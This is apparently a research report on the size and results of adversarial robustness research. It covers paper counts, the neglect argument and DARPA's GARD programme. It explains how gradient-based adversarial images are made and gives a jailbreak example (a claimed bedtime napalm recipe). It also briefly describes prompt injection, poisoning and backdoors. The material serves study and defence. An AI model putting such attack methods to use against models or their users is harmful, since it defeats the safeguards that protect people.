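# Adversarial robustness research: how large the effort has been and what it has achieved

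## What is being compared: research effort, robustness results and neglect

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The problem predates modern neural networks. By 2004, researchers were already studying how to get spam past filters that had learned from examples. The problem took its present form in 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) showed that a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network give it a wrong label of the researchers' choosing. The paper called such inputs adversarial examples. In one set of its illustrations, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

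Deliberate changes to an image reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise does. A network still labelled about half of handwritten digits correctly (51%) when noise had left them hardly readable, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought the targeted networks' accuracy down to 0%. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained separately on different data.

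Researchers have since written thousands of papers on adversarial robustness, many of them since 2022 about chatbots, where a cleverly worded request can get past a model's safety training. Even with defences, models still perform much worse under attack than on ordinary inputs. One possible explanation is neglect, meaning that too few people worked on the problem. Whether that is right depends on how one measures robustness and effort, and on which of several possible meanings the claim has.

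### How an adversarial example works

In the best-known illustration, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After an alteration that people cannot see, it labels the photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives these figures in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, shows how to make the picture. The classifier, Google's Inception v3, assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels. Training such a network means adjusting its internal weights, over and over, in whatever direction makes the right answers more probable. The attacker leaves the weights alone and applies the same calculus to the photograph. For each of the 268,203 numbers that make up the image, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering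 it makes "guacamole" more probable, and nudges it that way. Any number that has strayed too far from the original goes back to the permitted limit, and the cycle starts again. With x for the original image, x̂ for the altered one, α for the step size and ε for the limit, each round is:

x̂ ← x̂ + α · ∇ log P(guacamole | x̂), then clip x̂ to the range from x − ε to x + ε.

Athalye ran 100 rounds with ε at 2/255, which let each brightness value in a digital image change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A value of 120 could end up anywhere from 118 to 122.

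Tilting this image slightly makes the classifier label it "tabby cat" again. Athalye then optimised the attack over many random rotations at once, with a looser limit of 8/255, and the classifier still labelled the image "guacamole" when it was tilted. The research group labsix applied the idea to physical objects. Its *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) presents a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 classified as a rifle from every viewpoint.

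### Threat models, budgets and robust accuracy

Researchers test robustness against a threat model, which is a set of rules about the attacker that they fix in advance. Without limits, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of guacamole, and the classifier's answer would reveal nothing about its robustness. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a threat model usually covers the attacker's goals (whether any wrong label is a success or only a chosen one), knowledge (such as whether they know the model's weights) and capabilities (such as how much of the input they may change). If a defence comes without a threat model, its claims can't be tested, because nobody can tell which attacks count against it. By a convention from cryptography, researchers assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because the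 design of a defence rarely stays secret.

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an input. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the most commonly adopted setting for images as a budget of 8/255 per pixel value and an attacker who has full access to the model. Under this budget, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the brightness range in either direction, and the attacker can change every value in the image at once.

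Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 of 100 unaltered test images, so its clean accuracy is 95%. That figure is realistic, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trained an ordinary network to 95% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker then alters each image within the budget, and the classifier still labels 50 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 45 out of 95, or 47%, if one counts only the images the classifier originally labelled correctly. Some papers count all 100, which would make it 50%.

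Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that an undefended image network generally fails completely against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. A robust accuracy of 50% would therefore reflect a defence. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images.

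Anyone can measure clean accuracy by running the test. Robust accuracy is harder to establish because it covers every permitted alteration of every image, and there are far too many to try. In practice, researchers run the best attack they have and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If a stronger attack later fools the model on 40 more of the 100 images, the reported figure drops from 50% to 10%, although the model has not changed. This is why Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence, and consider tests with off-the-shelf attacks of very limited use. For some models, a mathematical proof can also supply a lower bound, known as certified robustness. If the best attack leaves 50% accuracy and a proof guarantees that no change within the budget can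 alter the correct answer on 30 of the 100 images, the true figure lies between 30% and 50%.

Scores obtained under different rules also can't be compared. A model that withstands perturbations of 2/255 may fail at 8/255. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In Carlini's example, a user claims that their mother used to read out the recipe for napalm at bedtime. As with the cat picture, the model behaves well on ordinary inputs and badly on one built to make it fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, treats jailbreaking as the form that adversarial examples take in language models. Some jailbreaks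 come from the same kind of gradient calculation, used to search for a string of characters to append to the request. But in *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list differences that make jailbreaking harder to define and to evaluate. It is clear what counts as a wrong label, but nobody has a formal definition of harmful text. A budget makes sense for the cat because the picture must still look like a cat, whereas instructions for a bomb are unacceptable however the user phrases the request, so the attacker may write anything. Automatic search also works badly on text, because text comes in discrete pieces that cannot be changed by 2/255. When Rando and colleagues wrote, skilled people were still finding better attacks than programs could.

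Jailbreaks are arguably an easier problem than adversarial images. A language model has to avoid a few kinds of output in every context, whereas an image classifier has to get every image right, and a text prompt gives the attacker far fewer degrees of freedom than a million pixel values. Carlini accepts that the attacker has fewer options with text, but worries that nobody would be able to tell whether a proposed defence worked.

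Jailbreak tests are scored as much like image tests as possible. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that sets tests for AI systems, compares a model's baseline behaviour with its behaviour under attack, much as image tests compare clean accuracy with robust accuracy. But another language model usually judges whether a response counts as a failure, and such judges make mistakes. A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so a jailbreak result means little without some measure of how useful the model remains.

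### Four ways to count effort

Papers are the easiest thing to count, but the total depends heavily on which ones are included. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped the scholarly literature by citation links and found a cluster of 4,406 papers almost entirely about adversarial examples. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2026, assigns only 298 papers to adversarial robustness. Both figures can be right because the second count is much narrower. A language model read the titles and abstracts of papers accepted at three leading conferences, picked out those about frontier AI and misalignment, and sorted only those into subfields, which presumably excluded most work on image classifiers. Neither count measures quality. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers soon showed most defence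 papers to be wrong, and a count of papers includes both the failed defence and the paper that broke it.

Counting people introduces a different error, because many authors also work on other things. If four people each spend a quarter of a year on a paper, they do one person-year of work, but the author list shows four researchers. Counts by affiliation are just as unreliable. In the conference count, Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had staff on 107.

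Grants should be the firmest measure of research effort, but the amounts are often unpublished. DARPA's *GARD*, the public description of an American defence research programme on attacks that deceive AI, lists five participating organisations and the software they built, but no sums. Acknowledgements in papers help a little. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, is credited in 120 of the conference safety papers, but a credit may mean that it paid for a student's travel or for a laboratory's whole budget. Only about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers had a verified link to any of the safety organisations and funders on the list used for the count.

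Company spending is the least visible of all. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, but robustness is only one part of the safety work it counted. Staff who build filters for a commercial chatbot may publish nothing, and publication counts don't include the computing power they use. Rando and colleagues add that companies increasingly rely on complicated layers of defence and keep the details private. Publication counts therefore understate what companies do, and outsiders can only guess by how much.

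These errors are too large to allow a precise figure, and some inflate the total while others shrink it. An order-of-magnitude estimate is more reasonable, and it may be enough to judge whether the field is neglected.

### Three versions of the neglect claim

People who compare charitable causes use "neglect" in a technical sense. *Neglectedness*, an entry in the EA Forum's reference wiki, defines the term as the amount of resources now going to a problem. In ordinary speech the word also implies that the problem deserved more, so a fair reading is "little work relative to importance".

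A small amount of work does not by itself explain a poor result, because the work might have achieved little at any scale. The explanation also depends on what the careers charity 80,000 Hours calls solvability. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines this as the percentage of a problem that one could expect to solve by doubling the resources that go to it. A doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Anyone who blames neglect for weak robustness is therefore claiming both that effort was low and that more of it would have improved robustness considerably.

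The simplest version of the neglect claim is that too little work went into robustness in absolute terms. If so, there should be few papers, few person-years and little funding, and results should have improved as effort grew. Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in their robustness clusters before 2014, slow growth from about 2015 and a steep rise from about 2017. Several doublings in a few years make a rough natural experiment, and the claim gains support if robust accuracy rose with the number of papers. If accuracy flattened instead, the trouble lies elsewhere, possibly in the problem itself, which Carlini suspects was too hard in the form researchers chose. A weakness of this version is that nobody has said how much work would have been enough.

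A second version is that the effort may have been large, but far more work went into making models more capable. If so, the ratio of robustness work to capabilities work should be small. On one narrow measure it is tiny, since robustness papers were 298 of the 55,794 accepted conference papers, or about 0.5%. That alone shows very little, because most specialities within machine learning would also make up a small percentage. A sharper prediction is that the gap between clean and robust accuracy should have narrowed, or at least stopped growing, where robustness received a larger share of the field's attention. The share of accepted papers that concern AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so there is some variation to test against, although safety is a much wider category than robustness. Comparing money or computing power would be a better test than comparing papers, but companies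 keep their budgets secret.

It is also possible that many people worked on robustness, but on the wrong threats. DARPA complains that tests of AI robustness often use simplistic measures that may have no bearing on security, and Carlini says of his own example that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less neglected problems*, an essay on how to apply the idea of neglect, argues that what matters is the resources going to a particular solution, so a problem that gets a lot of work can still have neglected solutions. If this explanation is right, most of the literature should be about small pixel changes, with little on attacks that could hurt somebody, and results should improve once people work seriously on those attacks.

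Carlini and colleagues argue that the pixel work was a necessary step, not wasted effort. They concede that the small-change threat model is highly limited, but a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The misdirection version of the neglect claim can explain weak defences against threats that few people studied, but not why progress stalled on the image test itself, where the work was concentrated. Schwinn and colleagues attribute that stall to researchers chasing benchmark scores and evaluating their defences carelessly, so that much work produced little that lasted. On their account, more people working in the same way would not have helped much, whereas any version of the neglect claim implies that more people working on the right problem would have.

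## The arXiv literature on adversarial examples: how many papers

The size of the literature is one test of whether too few people, in absolute terms, have worked on adversarial robustness. Much of that literature is on arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers, often before journal or conference review. Nicholas Carlini's list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. Other counts of robustness work range from 298 papers to about 33,000, depending on the criteria for including a paper.

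### Carlini's list

Carlini (2018) wrote a reading list for people new to the field, and its November 2019 revision also pointed to an unfiltered list of "1000+" papers. Over the next 70 months the count rose to 13,697, nearly four doublings, at an average of about 180 papers a month or 2,200 a year. The starting figure is vague, but even if the list already held 2,000 papers in late 2019, the average would drop only to about 170 a month.

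The list probably grew by well under the average of 2,200 papers a year at first and by more than that at the end, since Toner and Acharya found that American and Chinese output in their robustness clusters was still climbing fast between 2018 and 2020. The list doubled nearly four times, which provides a rough natural experiment for testing the neglect claim, although paper counts are a crude measure of resources.

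Carlini's list inspired similar ones, including Lorenz (2024), which explicitly limits its entries to papers that focus mainly on adversarial examples or use them extensively. The second criterion allows papers that use adversarial examples as a tool for some other purpose. Lorenz cannot guarantee that the list is complete, and he leaves out the separate repository where cryptographers post their work. Lists of this kind also count every paper equally, whether it is a five-page student project or a year of work by ten people.

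### The continuation at Waseda University

After Carlini stopped maintaining the list, Waseda University's *New pages* announced a continuation that collects new arXiv papers every week without manual selection. By 1 September 2026, the Tokyo group had added 2,806 papers submitted since 15 September 2025.

A program selects the papers. It gives each word in a paper a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that paper and rare elsewhere (a method called TF-IDF). Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combines the weights into a score between 0% and 100%, and any paper that scores at least 40% goes on the list. The group trained the model on Carlini's 13,697 entries.

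On papers held back from training, the model reached an AUC of 0.998, which means it scores a randomly chosen paper from the list above a randomly chosen paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. But the accuracy of a count depends on how many of the papers above the cut-off belong there, and that depends on how rare the relevant papers are. Suppose 20,000 new papers appear in a month and 200 of them are about adversarial examples. A filter with an AUC of 0.998 could still wrongly admit 1% of the others, which would add 198 papers and make about half the resulting list wrong.

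The real list is much cleaner than this, but the count still depends heavily on the cut-off. In August 2026, 226 papers scored at least 40%, 171 scored at least 50%, and 77 scored at least 80%. The 226 scores add up to about 152, so if a score of 60% meant a 60% chance that Carlini would have listed the paper, he would have listed about 152 of them. He would presumably also have listed some papers that scored below 40% and so are missing from the list, which offsets the overcount by an unknown amount.

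The two totals add up to 16,503 papers, of which 13,697 fit Carlini's notion of the subject and 2,806 have wording that resembles theirs. The sum is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude, but these totals can't show whether the field sped up after September 2025. Waseda's additions run at about 2,900 a year, a third above the earlier average. If the group had set the cut-off at 50%, and if August is typical, the pace would have been about 2,200 a year, the same as before.

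### What one month of papers was about

The August list gives every title, and all 226 papers were sorted by hand according to topic. The category for images and other vision includes papers about cameras on cars and robots. It also includes general robustness papers whose titles name no kind of data, because such work is usually tested on images. The language model category covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. It also covers attacks on image generators through their text prompts. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data or with the documents it looks up. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on cue.

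| Subject | Mainly attack | Mainly defence | Both or neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and other vision | 29 | 19 | 14 | 62 |
| Language models | 31 | 22 | 21 | 74 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 21 | 14 | 7 | 42 |
| Other data, verification and theory | 3 | 5 | 13 | 21 |
| Misclassified | – | – | – | 27 |
| All | 84 | 60 | 55 | 226 |

Titles give limited evidence of what a paper is about, and another person sorting them would probably classify a dozen or two differently. Papers on models that take both images and text were the hardest to classify. A paper about a sticker that blinds a robot was counted under vision, and one about an image that helps jailbreak a chatbot was counted under language models.

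About 12% of the entries do not belong on a list of papers about attacking models through their inputs or training data. The least relevant include a paper on measuring Spectre, a flaw in computer processors, and one on allocating resources in a mathematical game called General Lotto. A paper on firewalls that detect malicious database commands scored 73%, presumably because it is full of words like "attack" and "injection". Others are related security research, such as work on protecting a model against theft.

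Even without those, most of the papers on the list are no longer about adversarial examples like the tabby cat classified as guacamole. A third of the month's papers are about language models, and just over a quarter are about images. Nearly a fifth are about poisoning and backdoors, which corrupt a model or its training data. If August was typical of the year, roughly 1,000 of the 2,806 papers are about altered images, network traffic, malware and similar inputs, or the mathematics of resisting them.

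A paper's subject also affects its score. Of the 77 papers that scored at least 80%, 40 are about vision and 16 about language models. Of the 55 that scored below 50%, four are about vision, 23 are about language models and 14 are misclassified. This is probably because the program learned its vocabulary from a list compiled largely before chatbots, so a typical jailbreak paper is less like its training examples. *GPT-Red*, a July paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues on training a model to attack other models, scored 47%, so a 50% cut-off would have excluded it. Waseda University's count therefore probably includes too few language-model papers, and the misclassified papers have similarly low scores.

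The titles also give some indication of how realistic the attacks were. Of the 29 titles on image attacks, five name a patch, a texture, clothing or some other physical attack, and others name targets such as face recognition, chest X-rays and drones' tracking systems. A title does not show how large a change the attacker was allowed to make or whether anyone would bother to mount the attack. The sample is therefore only slight evidence against the view that researchers did nothing but make small changes to pixels.

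Of the 199 correctly classified papers, 60 (30%) are about defences. Those 60 make up 42% of the 144 papers that are clearly about either attack or defence, and 27% of all 226 papers, including the misclassified ones. The 30% share varies little across the large subjects, at 31% for vision, 30% for language models and 33% for poisoning and backdoors.

Six papers were hard to classify because they use adversarial methods to protect people from models. One disguises a person's web traffic so that an eavesdropper's classifier cannot recognise the sites they visit, and another alters photographs so that face-swapping software fails on them. Their titles use the word "defence", but technically each method attacks a model, so the papers are counted under "both or neither".

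If 30% of Carlini's 13,697 entries were papers mainly proposing or improving a defence, there would be about 4,100 of them. The range from 27% to 42% gives 3,700 to 5,800. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from one month of 2026 to a decade with a different mix of subjects. Still, researchers have probably published thousands of defences, so the 2019 remark by Carlini and colleagues that others soon broke most of them describes a large amount of work.

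### Counts from databases of published research

Carlini and his successors looked only at arXiv. Toner and Acharya looked for whole citation clusters devoted to AI safety, using a database that merges several large collections of scholarly literature, including journals and Chinese sources.

They used keywords such as "adversarial example" and "machine learning security" to find 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

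The largest cluster by far has 4,406 papers on adversarial examples, an estimated 96% of them relevant. Two smaller clusters also fall under robustness. One has 967 papers and mixes adversarial examples with poisoning and backdoors. The other has 781 papers, mostly on testing and verifying machine-learning systems. The three clusters hold 6,154 papers, about 40% of the total, or about 5,600 after weighting each cluster by its estimated relevance. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, has 5,004 papers, and reward learning, which tries to infer what people want a system to do, has 4,039.

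Toner and Acharya worked with whole clusters of papers, so they missed relevant papers scattered elsewhere, and they expected there were many. They call the exercise exploratory. Their figures are also old, because they drew the clusters before a major update of the database in August 2021. The adversarial literature was then a fraction of its present size, but robustness was already the largest of their three areas. They wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had led researchers to neglect related problems.

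The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes newer figures from a similar database, the Merged Academic Corpus, in its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends. ETO works with analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the cluster study. In 2026 ETO extended the data to the end of 2024 and added adversarial machine learning as a separate subject (*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*).

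ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* counts 8,984 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in China, or 27% of the total, and 6,064 with an author in the United States, or 18%. Both figures imply a total of about 33,000, more than double Carlini's entire list, even though that list covers a longer period. Part of the difference must be journal and conference articles that were not posted on arXiv. The subject is also broader, since adversarial machine learning normally includes poisoning and attacks on privacy. The count may also include some work on generative adversarial networks, an image-generation technique that has little in common with adversarial examples besides the word "adversarial".

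National figures show differences in growth that a worldwide total would hide. American output on adversarial machine learning was 9% lower in 2024 than in 2019, while Chinese output was 105% higher. Over the same period, according to ETO, American output on all AI rose by 35% and Chinese output by 119%. Adversarial work's share of AI articles therefore fell by about a third in the United States and by about 6% in China. This supports the relative version of the neglect claim, at least for the United States. Indian output, however, grew almost fivefold, from a base that must have been small.

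The articles in this count are overwhelmingly academic. Microsoft, the most prolific company, has 140, and the ten leading companies have at most 836 between them, about 2.5% of the total. Nine of the ten most prolific organisations are Chinese universities or research institutes, and the tenth is in Singapore.

The 33,000 articles outnumber the roughly 23,000 that ETO counts over the same six years on autonomy, a category that covers self-driving vehicles and multi-agent systems. ETO counts more than 130,000 on large language models, where the number of articles grew by 886%.

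### Safety's share of AI research

People who believe that robustness is neglected often cite the small share of AI research devoted to safety in general. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that share at about 2% and counted roughly 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had counted about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022.

The current edition suggests a higher share, about 3%. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which makes that total about 56,000. China's 459,932 AI articles are a quarter of all AI research, which makes that total about 1.8 million. Some of the rise from 2% may come from changes to the database, because ETO also improved its records of authors' institutions and expanded its classification of research fields.

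ETO defines safety broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including explainability, fairness and some work on how people use computers. Staff read some articles and marked which ones fit. Engineers then wrote simple rules to imitate those judgements, kept the ones that were right at least 74% of the time on a test set, and used them to train a program that labelled the remaining articles. ETO tells readers to treat the results as estimates.

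The safety total leaves out many adversarial machine learning articles, even though the definition explicitly includes adversarial examples. China has 8,984 adversarial articles but only 6,772 safety articles, so at least 2,200 of the adversarial ones did not qualify as safety research. India has 3,848 adversarial articles and 2,327 safety articles.

ETO's rules of thumb may explain why. An article is less likely to count as safety if it presents benchmark gains as the main evidence of its value, as a typical image defence does. The rules also exclude most work on privacy and the use of AI to detect network intruders. As a measure of robustness work, the 2% or 3% therefore omits thousands of papers that are almost entirely about robustness. Adversarial machine learning alone makes up about 1.8% of AI articles in these data. Toner and Acharya arrived at less than 1% for safety as a whole because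 they looked for only three kinds of work and counted only papers in the eight clusters.

### Why the conference count is in the hundreds

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 298 adversarial robustness papers, compared with thousands of preprints, because its search is much narrower. It covers only papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. These conferences reject 70% to 80% of submissions, and plenty of robustness research appears instead at computer vision or computer security conferences. The tracker lists the exclusion of preprints, workshop papers and rejected work as an important limitation.

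The sorting narrows the count further, because only papers classed as AI safety go into the 17 subdomains, including adversarial robustness. The other classes are truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Most work on image classifiers probably falls under reliability.

The early years show how much this removes. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found only 105 safety papers in those years (26, 31 and 48), and robustness was just one part of them. By August 2021, a single citation cluster already held 4,406 papers on adversarial examples. The three conferences accepted 13,341 papers from 2020 to 2022, and very likely more than a few dozen of them dealt with adversarial examples, the most popular problem in robustness. Nearly all the image work must have gone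 into the other classes.

The one-label rule also splits related research across subdomains. The tracker has 286 papers under red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 199 under safeguards. A paper on jailbreaking a chatbot might be labeled robustness or red-teaming, and a paper on a filter that blocks jailbreaks might be labeled robustness or safeguards. Together, the three subdomains have 783 papers, a third of the 2,328 safety papers and 1.4% of all papers the conferences accepted.

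The counts in the thousands make it hard to argue that adversarial examples have been neglected in absolute terms. The conference counts, which are in the hundreds, come closer to measuring how much of the best-reviewed research deals with attacks on the kind of models that companies now sell. Nearly all of that research dates from the last three years. Across the whole period, interpretability has 657 papers, more than twice as many as adversarial robustness alone, and it took the lead in 2023. Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together have more papers than interpretability.

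## DARPA's GARD programme, other funding, and the number of researchers

Paper counts don't show how much work went into each paper or who paid for it. The best-documented funding came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) started in 2019 and wound down in 2024. DARPA published the programme's aims, numerical goals and part of its budget, so readers can compare the results with the goals.

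### What DARPA asked for

When DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, it gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Hava Siegelmann, then the programme's manager, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". Each existing defence protected against the attacks its designers had in mind but failed against others. DARPA wanted defences that would hold against the many attacks possible in a given situation. Siegelmann compared such defences to the immune system, which remembers an infection and responds better the next time.

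In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA wrote that the field seemed "increasingly pessimistic", that defending a model might be much harder than attacking it, and that recent theory suggested attacks on deep networks were inevitable. It considered adversarial training promising because it works against any attack that stays within the perturbation budget. But training was slow, and the protection disappeared when the attacker changed the input in a way the budget did not measure. For example, a model trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may have no defence against a sticker, which makes large changes to a few pixels.

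Several of DARPA's complaints match the version of the neglect claim that says research was misdirected. Most researchers worked on still images and altered them digitally, often using datasets too simple to show much about large systems. Few had studied physical attacks such as stickers on street signs, although these matter most to real systems. DARPA knew of no published physical attacks or defences for audio.

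Every team in DARPA's GARD programme had to defend image models, using datasets on the scale of ImageNet (more than a million photographs), and also models for sound, video or both. Each phase included at least one test in the physical world. Teams had to report how much computing power a defence needed, and they could work on poisoned training data as well as altered inputs. DARPA would not pay for research that dealt only with specific attacks, or for methods that detect an attack without resisting it. It also excluded work on resistance to random noise, on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce.

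Text was only optional in GARD, as were infrared and laser sensors. The programme was designed in 2019 without chatbots in mind, so it contributes very little to the record on jailbreaks.

### Phases and numerical goals

GARD had three phases over 48 months, and DARPA told applicants to assume a start in December 2019. The goals rose with each phase.

| Phase | Length | Sensors | Lost accuracy to recover | Gain over existing defence, images | Gain over existing defence, sound and video |
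|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One camera or microphone | Over 30% | Over 1.3 times | Over 1.3 times |
| 2 | 18 months | Several cameras or microphones | Over 70% | Over 2 times | Over 10 times |
| 3 | 18 months | Mixed, such as video with sound | Over 95% | Over 3 times | Over 100 times |

DARPA defined both measures from four accuracy figures. N is the accuracy of an undefended model when nobody attacks it, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new one:

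share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

gain over existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

If an attack reduces an image classifier's accuracy from 95% to 0%, a defence would have to keep accuracy under attack above 28.5% to meet the phase 1 goal. The phase 2 goal would be 66.5%, and the phase 3 goal just over 90%, within five points of the classifier's accuracy without an attack. DARPA wanted defences to reach this level, which is close to a solution, within four years.

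The two goals were compatible only if existing defences were poor. If an existing defence already kept 50% of images correct, a threefold gain would require 150%, which is impossible. The phase 3 goal for images could therefore be met only in tests where existing defences recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy, and the goal for sound and video only where they recovered less than 1%. DARPA also said the targets had to be "in the 90th percentile" of results on random samples. It is unclear whether this meant that nine samples in ten had to meet the goal or only the best one in ten.

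Another weakness was that DARPA used only published attacks and barred the teams from developing new ones for their research. The testing contractor kept a library of these attacks, added new ones as other researchers published them, and adapted them to each scenario, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one. These tests were less demanding than the adaptive attacks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. A defence could have met every goal in the table and then failed against an attacker who studied how it worked. The order of the phases made this more likely, because attackers who could only send queries to the model entered the tests in phase 2, and attackers with full knowledge of it, the usual assumption in the literature, entered only in phase 3.

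### The teams and their awards

DARPA planned several awards for defences and a single one for the testing framework. No organisation could win both kinds, so that none would test its own defence. DARPA didn't fix the size of the awards in advance.

The largest award whose amount is public is $3.1 million over four years, described in the University of Maryland's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Tom Goldstein led the project with four colleagues from his department and Jonathan Katz of George Mason University. They planned to defend against altered inputs and poisoned training data, and to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed against some of their defences. They also wanted to study systems whose security, as far as Goldstein knew, nobody had examined, such as copyright detectors and stock-trading bots.

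Georgia Tech received $1.3 million as part of a team led by Intel, the prime contractor, which described the whole effort only as "multimillion-dollar". The team worked on object detectors, programs that find and label things in a picture. Polo Chau, who led the Georgia Tech side, had earlier worked on ShapeShifter, which made stop signs disappear from a detector's output. For GARD, the team planned to check whether a detector's output made sense. People should not float in the air and overlap in odd ways, and an object should not vanish from one video frame and return in the next. The team also planned to check that objects had the right parts, so that something labelled a bicycle would need to have a bicycle's parts. An attacker would have to satisfy all the checks at once.

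This idea is more general than training on one kind of altered pixel, but it still fails if the attacker finds an input that passes every check. The announcements were made at the start of the work, so they describe plans and give no results.

### How much DARPA spent

DARPA's 2019 budget justification to Congress, *Defense Research Sciences*, lists $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal 2019 and a request for $17.2 million in fiscal 2020. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon later requested $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the programme would be over. These figures total $33.3 million. Most are requests, which Congress and DARPA can later change.

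If DARPA spent between $10 million and $17.2 million in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2023, GARD cost between $63 million and $85 million in total. Spending may well have been higher in the middle of the programme, when all the teams were at work. At $26 million a year, the amount DARPA requested for its explainable AI programme in fiscal 2020, the total would be about $111 million. A reasonable estimate is therefore $60 million to $110 million, including $4.4 million for the Maryland and Georgia Tech awards.

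GARD was an ordinary size for a DARPA programme on AI. For fiscal 2020, DARPA requested $17.2 million for GARD, $16.8 million for research on machine common sense and $14.5 million for learning from fewer labelled examples. GARD made up about 8% of the maths and computer science project that contained all three. DARPA's budget book for applied research, *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), lists larger requests for explainable AI ($26.1 million) and for Assured Autonomy ($25.6 million), a programme to guarantee that self-driving and similar systems behave safely. The agency told DefenseScoop that it had invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through its AI Next campaign. GARD's estimated cost is equivalent to 3% to 6% of that.

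Including neighbouring programmes would make the total larger. Assured Autonomy alone had $58.8 million over fiscal 2018 to 2020, counting the 2020 request, but it mainly dealt with machines that learn and then meet unfamiliar conditions, rather than with an opponent who looks for the worst possible input. DARPA also opened a smaller call in July 2020, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), and gave applicants under three weeks to respond.

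### What GARD produced

GARD's most visible results are testing tools. DARPA (2021) announced that GARD researchers had released four of them to the public. Armory is a testbed for running defences against known attacks in set scenarios, so that others can repeat the tests. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences that Armory draws on. It existed before GARD, which extended it. APRICOT is a set of images for studying adversarial patches, the printed stickers that make object detectors fail. The fourth tool, from Google Research, is a collection of defences known not to work, which researchers use to practise finding out why defences fail.

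Bruce Draper, who had taken over the programme by then, said GARD was following the example of cryptography, where designers let everybody try to break their systems. The practice defences were a response to a common failure that DARPA described in the same announcement. Developers often believed their defence worked against a range of attacks, then found that even a small variation defeated it. DARPA had set up GARD nearly three years earlier in response to almost the same complaint.

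There is less evidence about the defences themselves. DefenseScoop reported that Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns. He added that DARPA had developed some new algorithms with researchers at Google. Some of the tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was created in 2022 to spread AI through the armed services and could adapt the tools to military needs.

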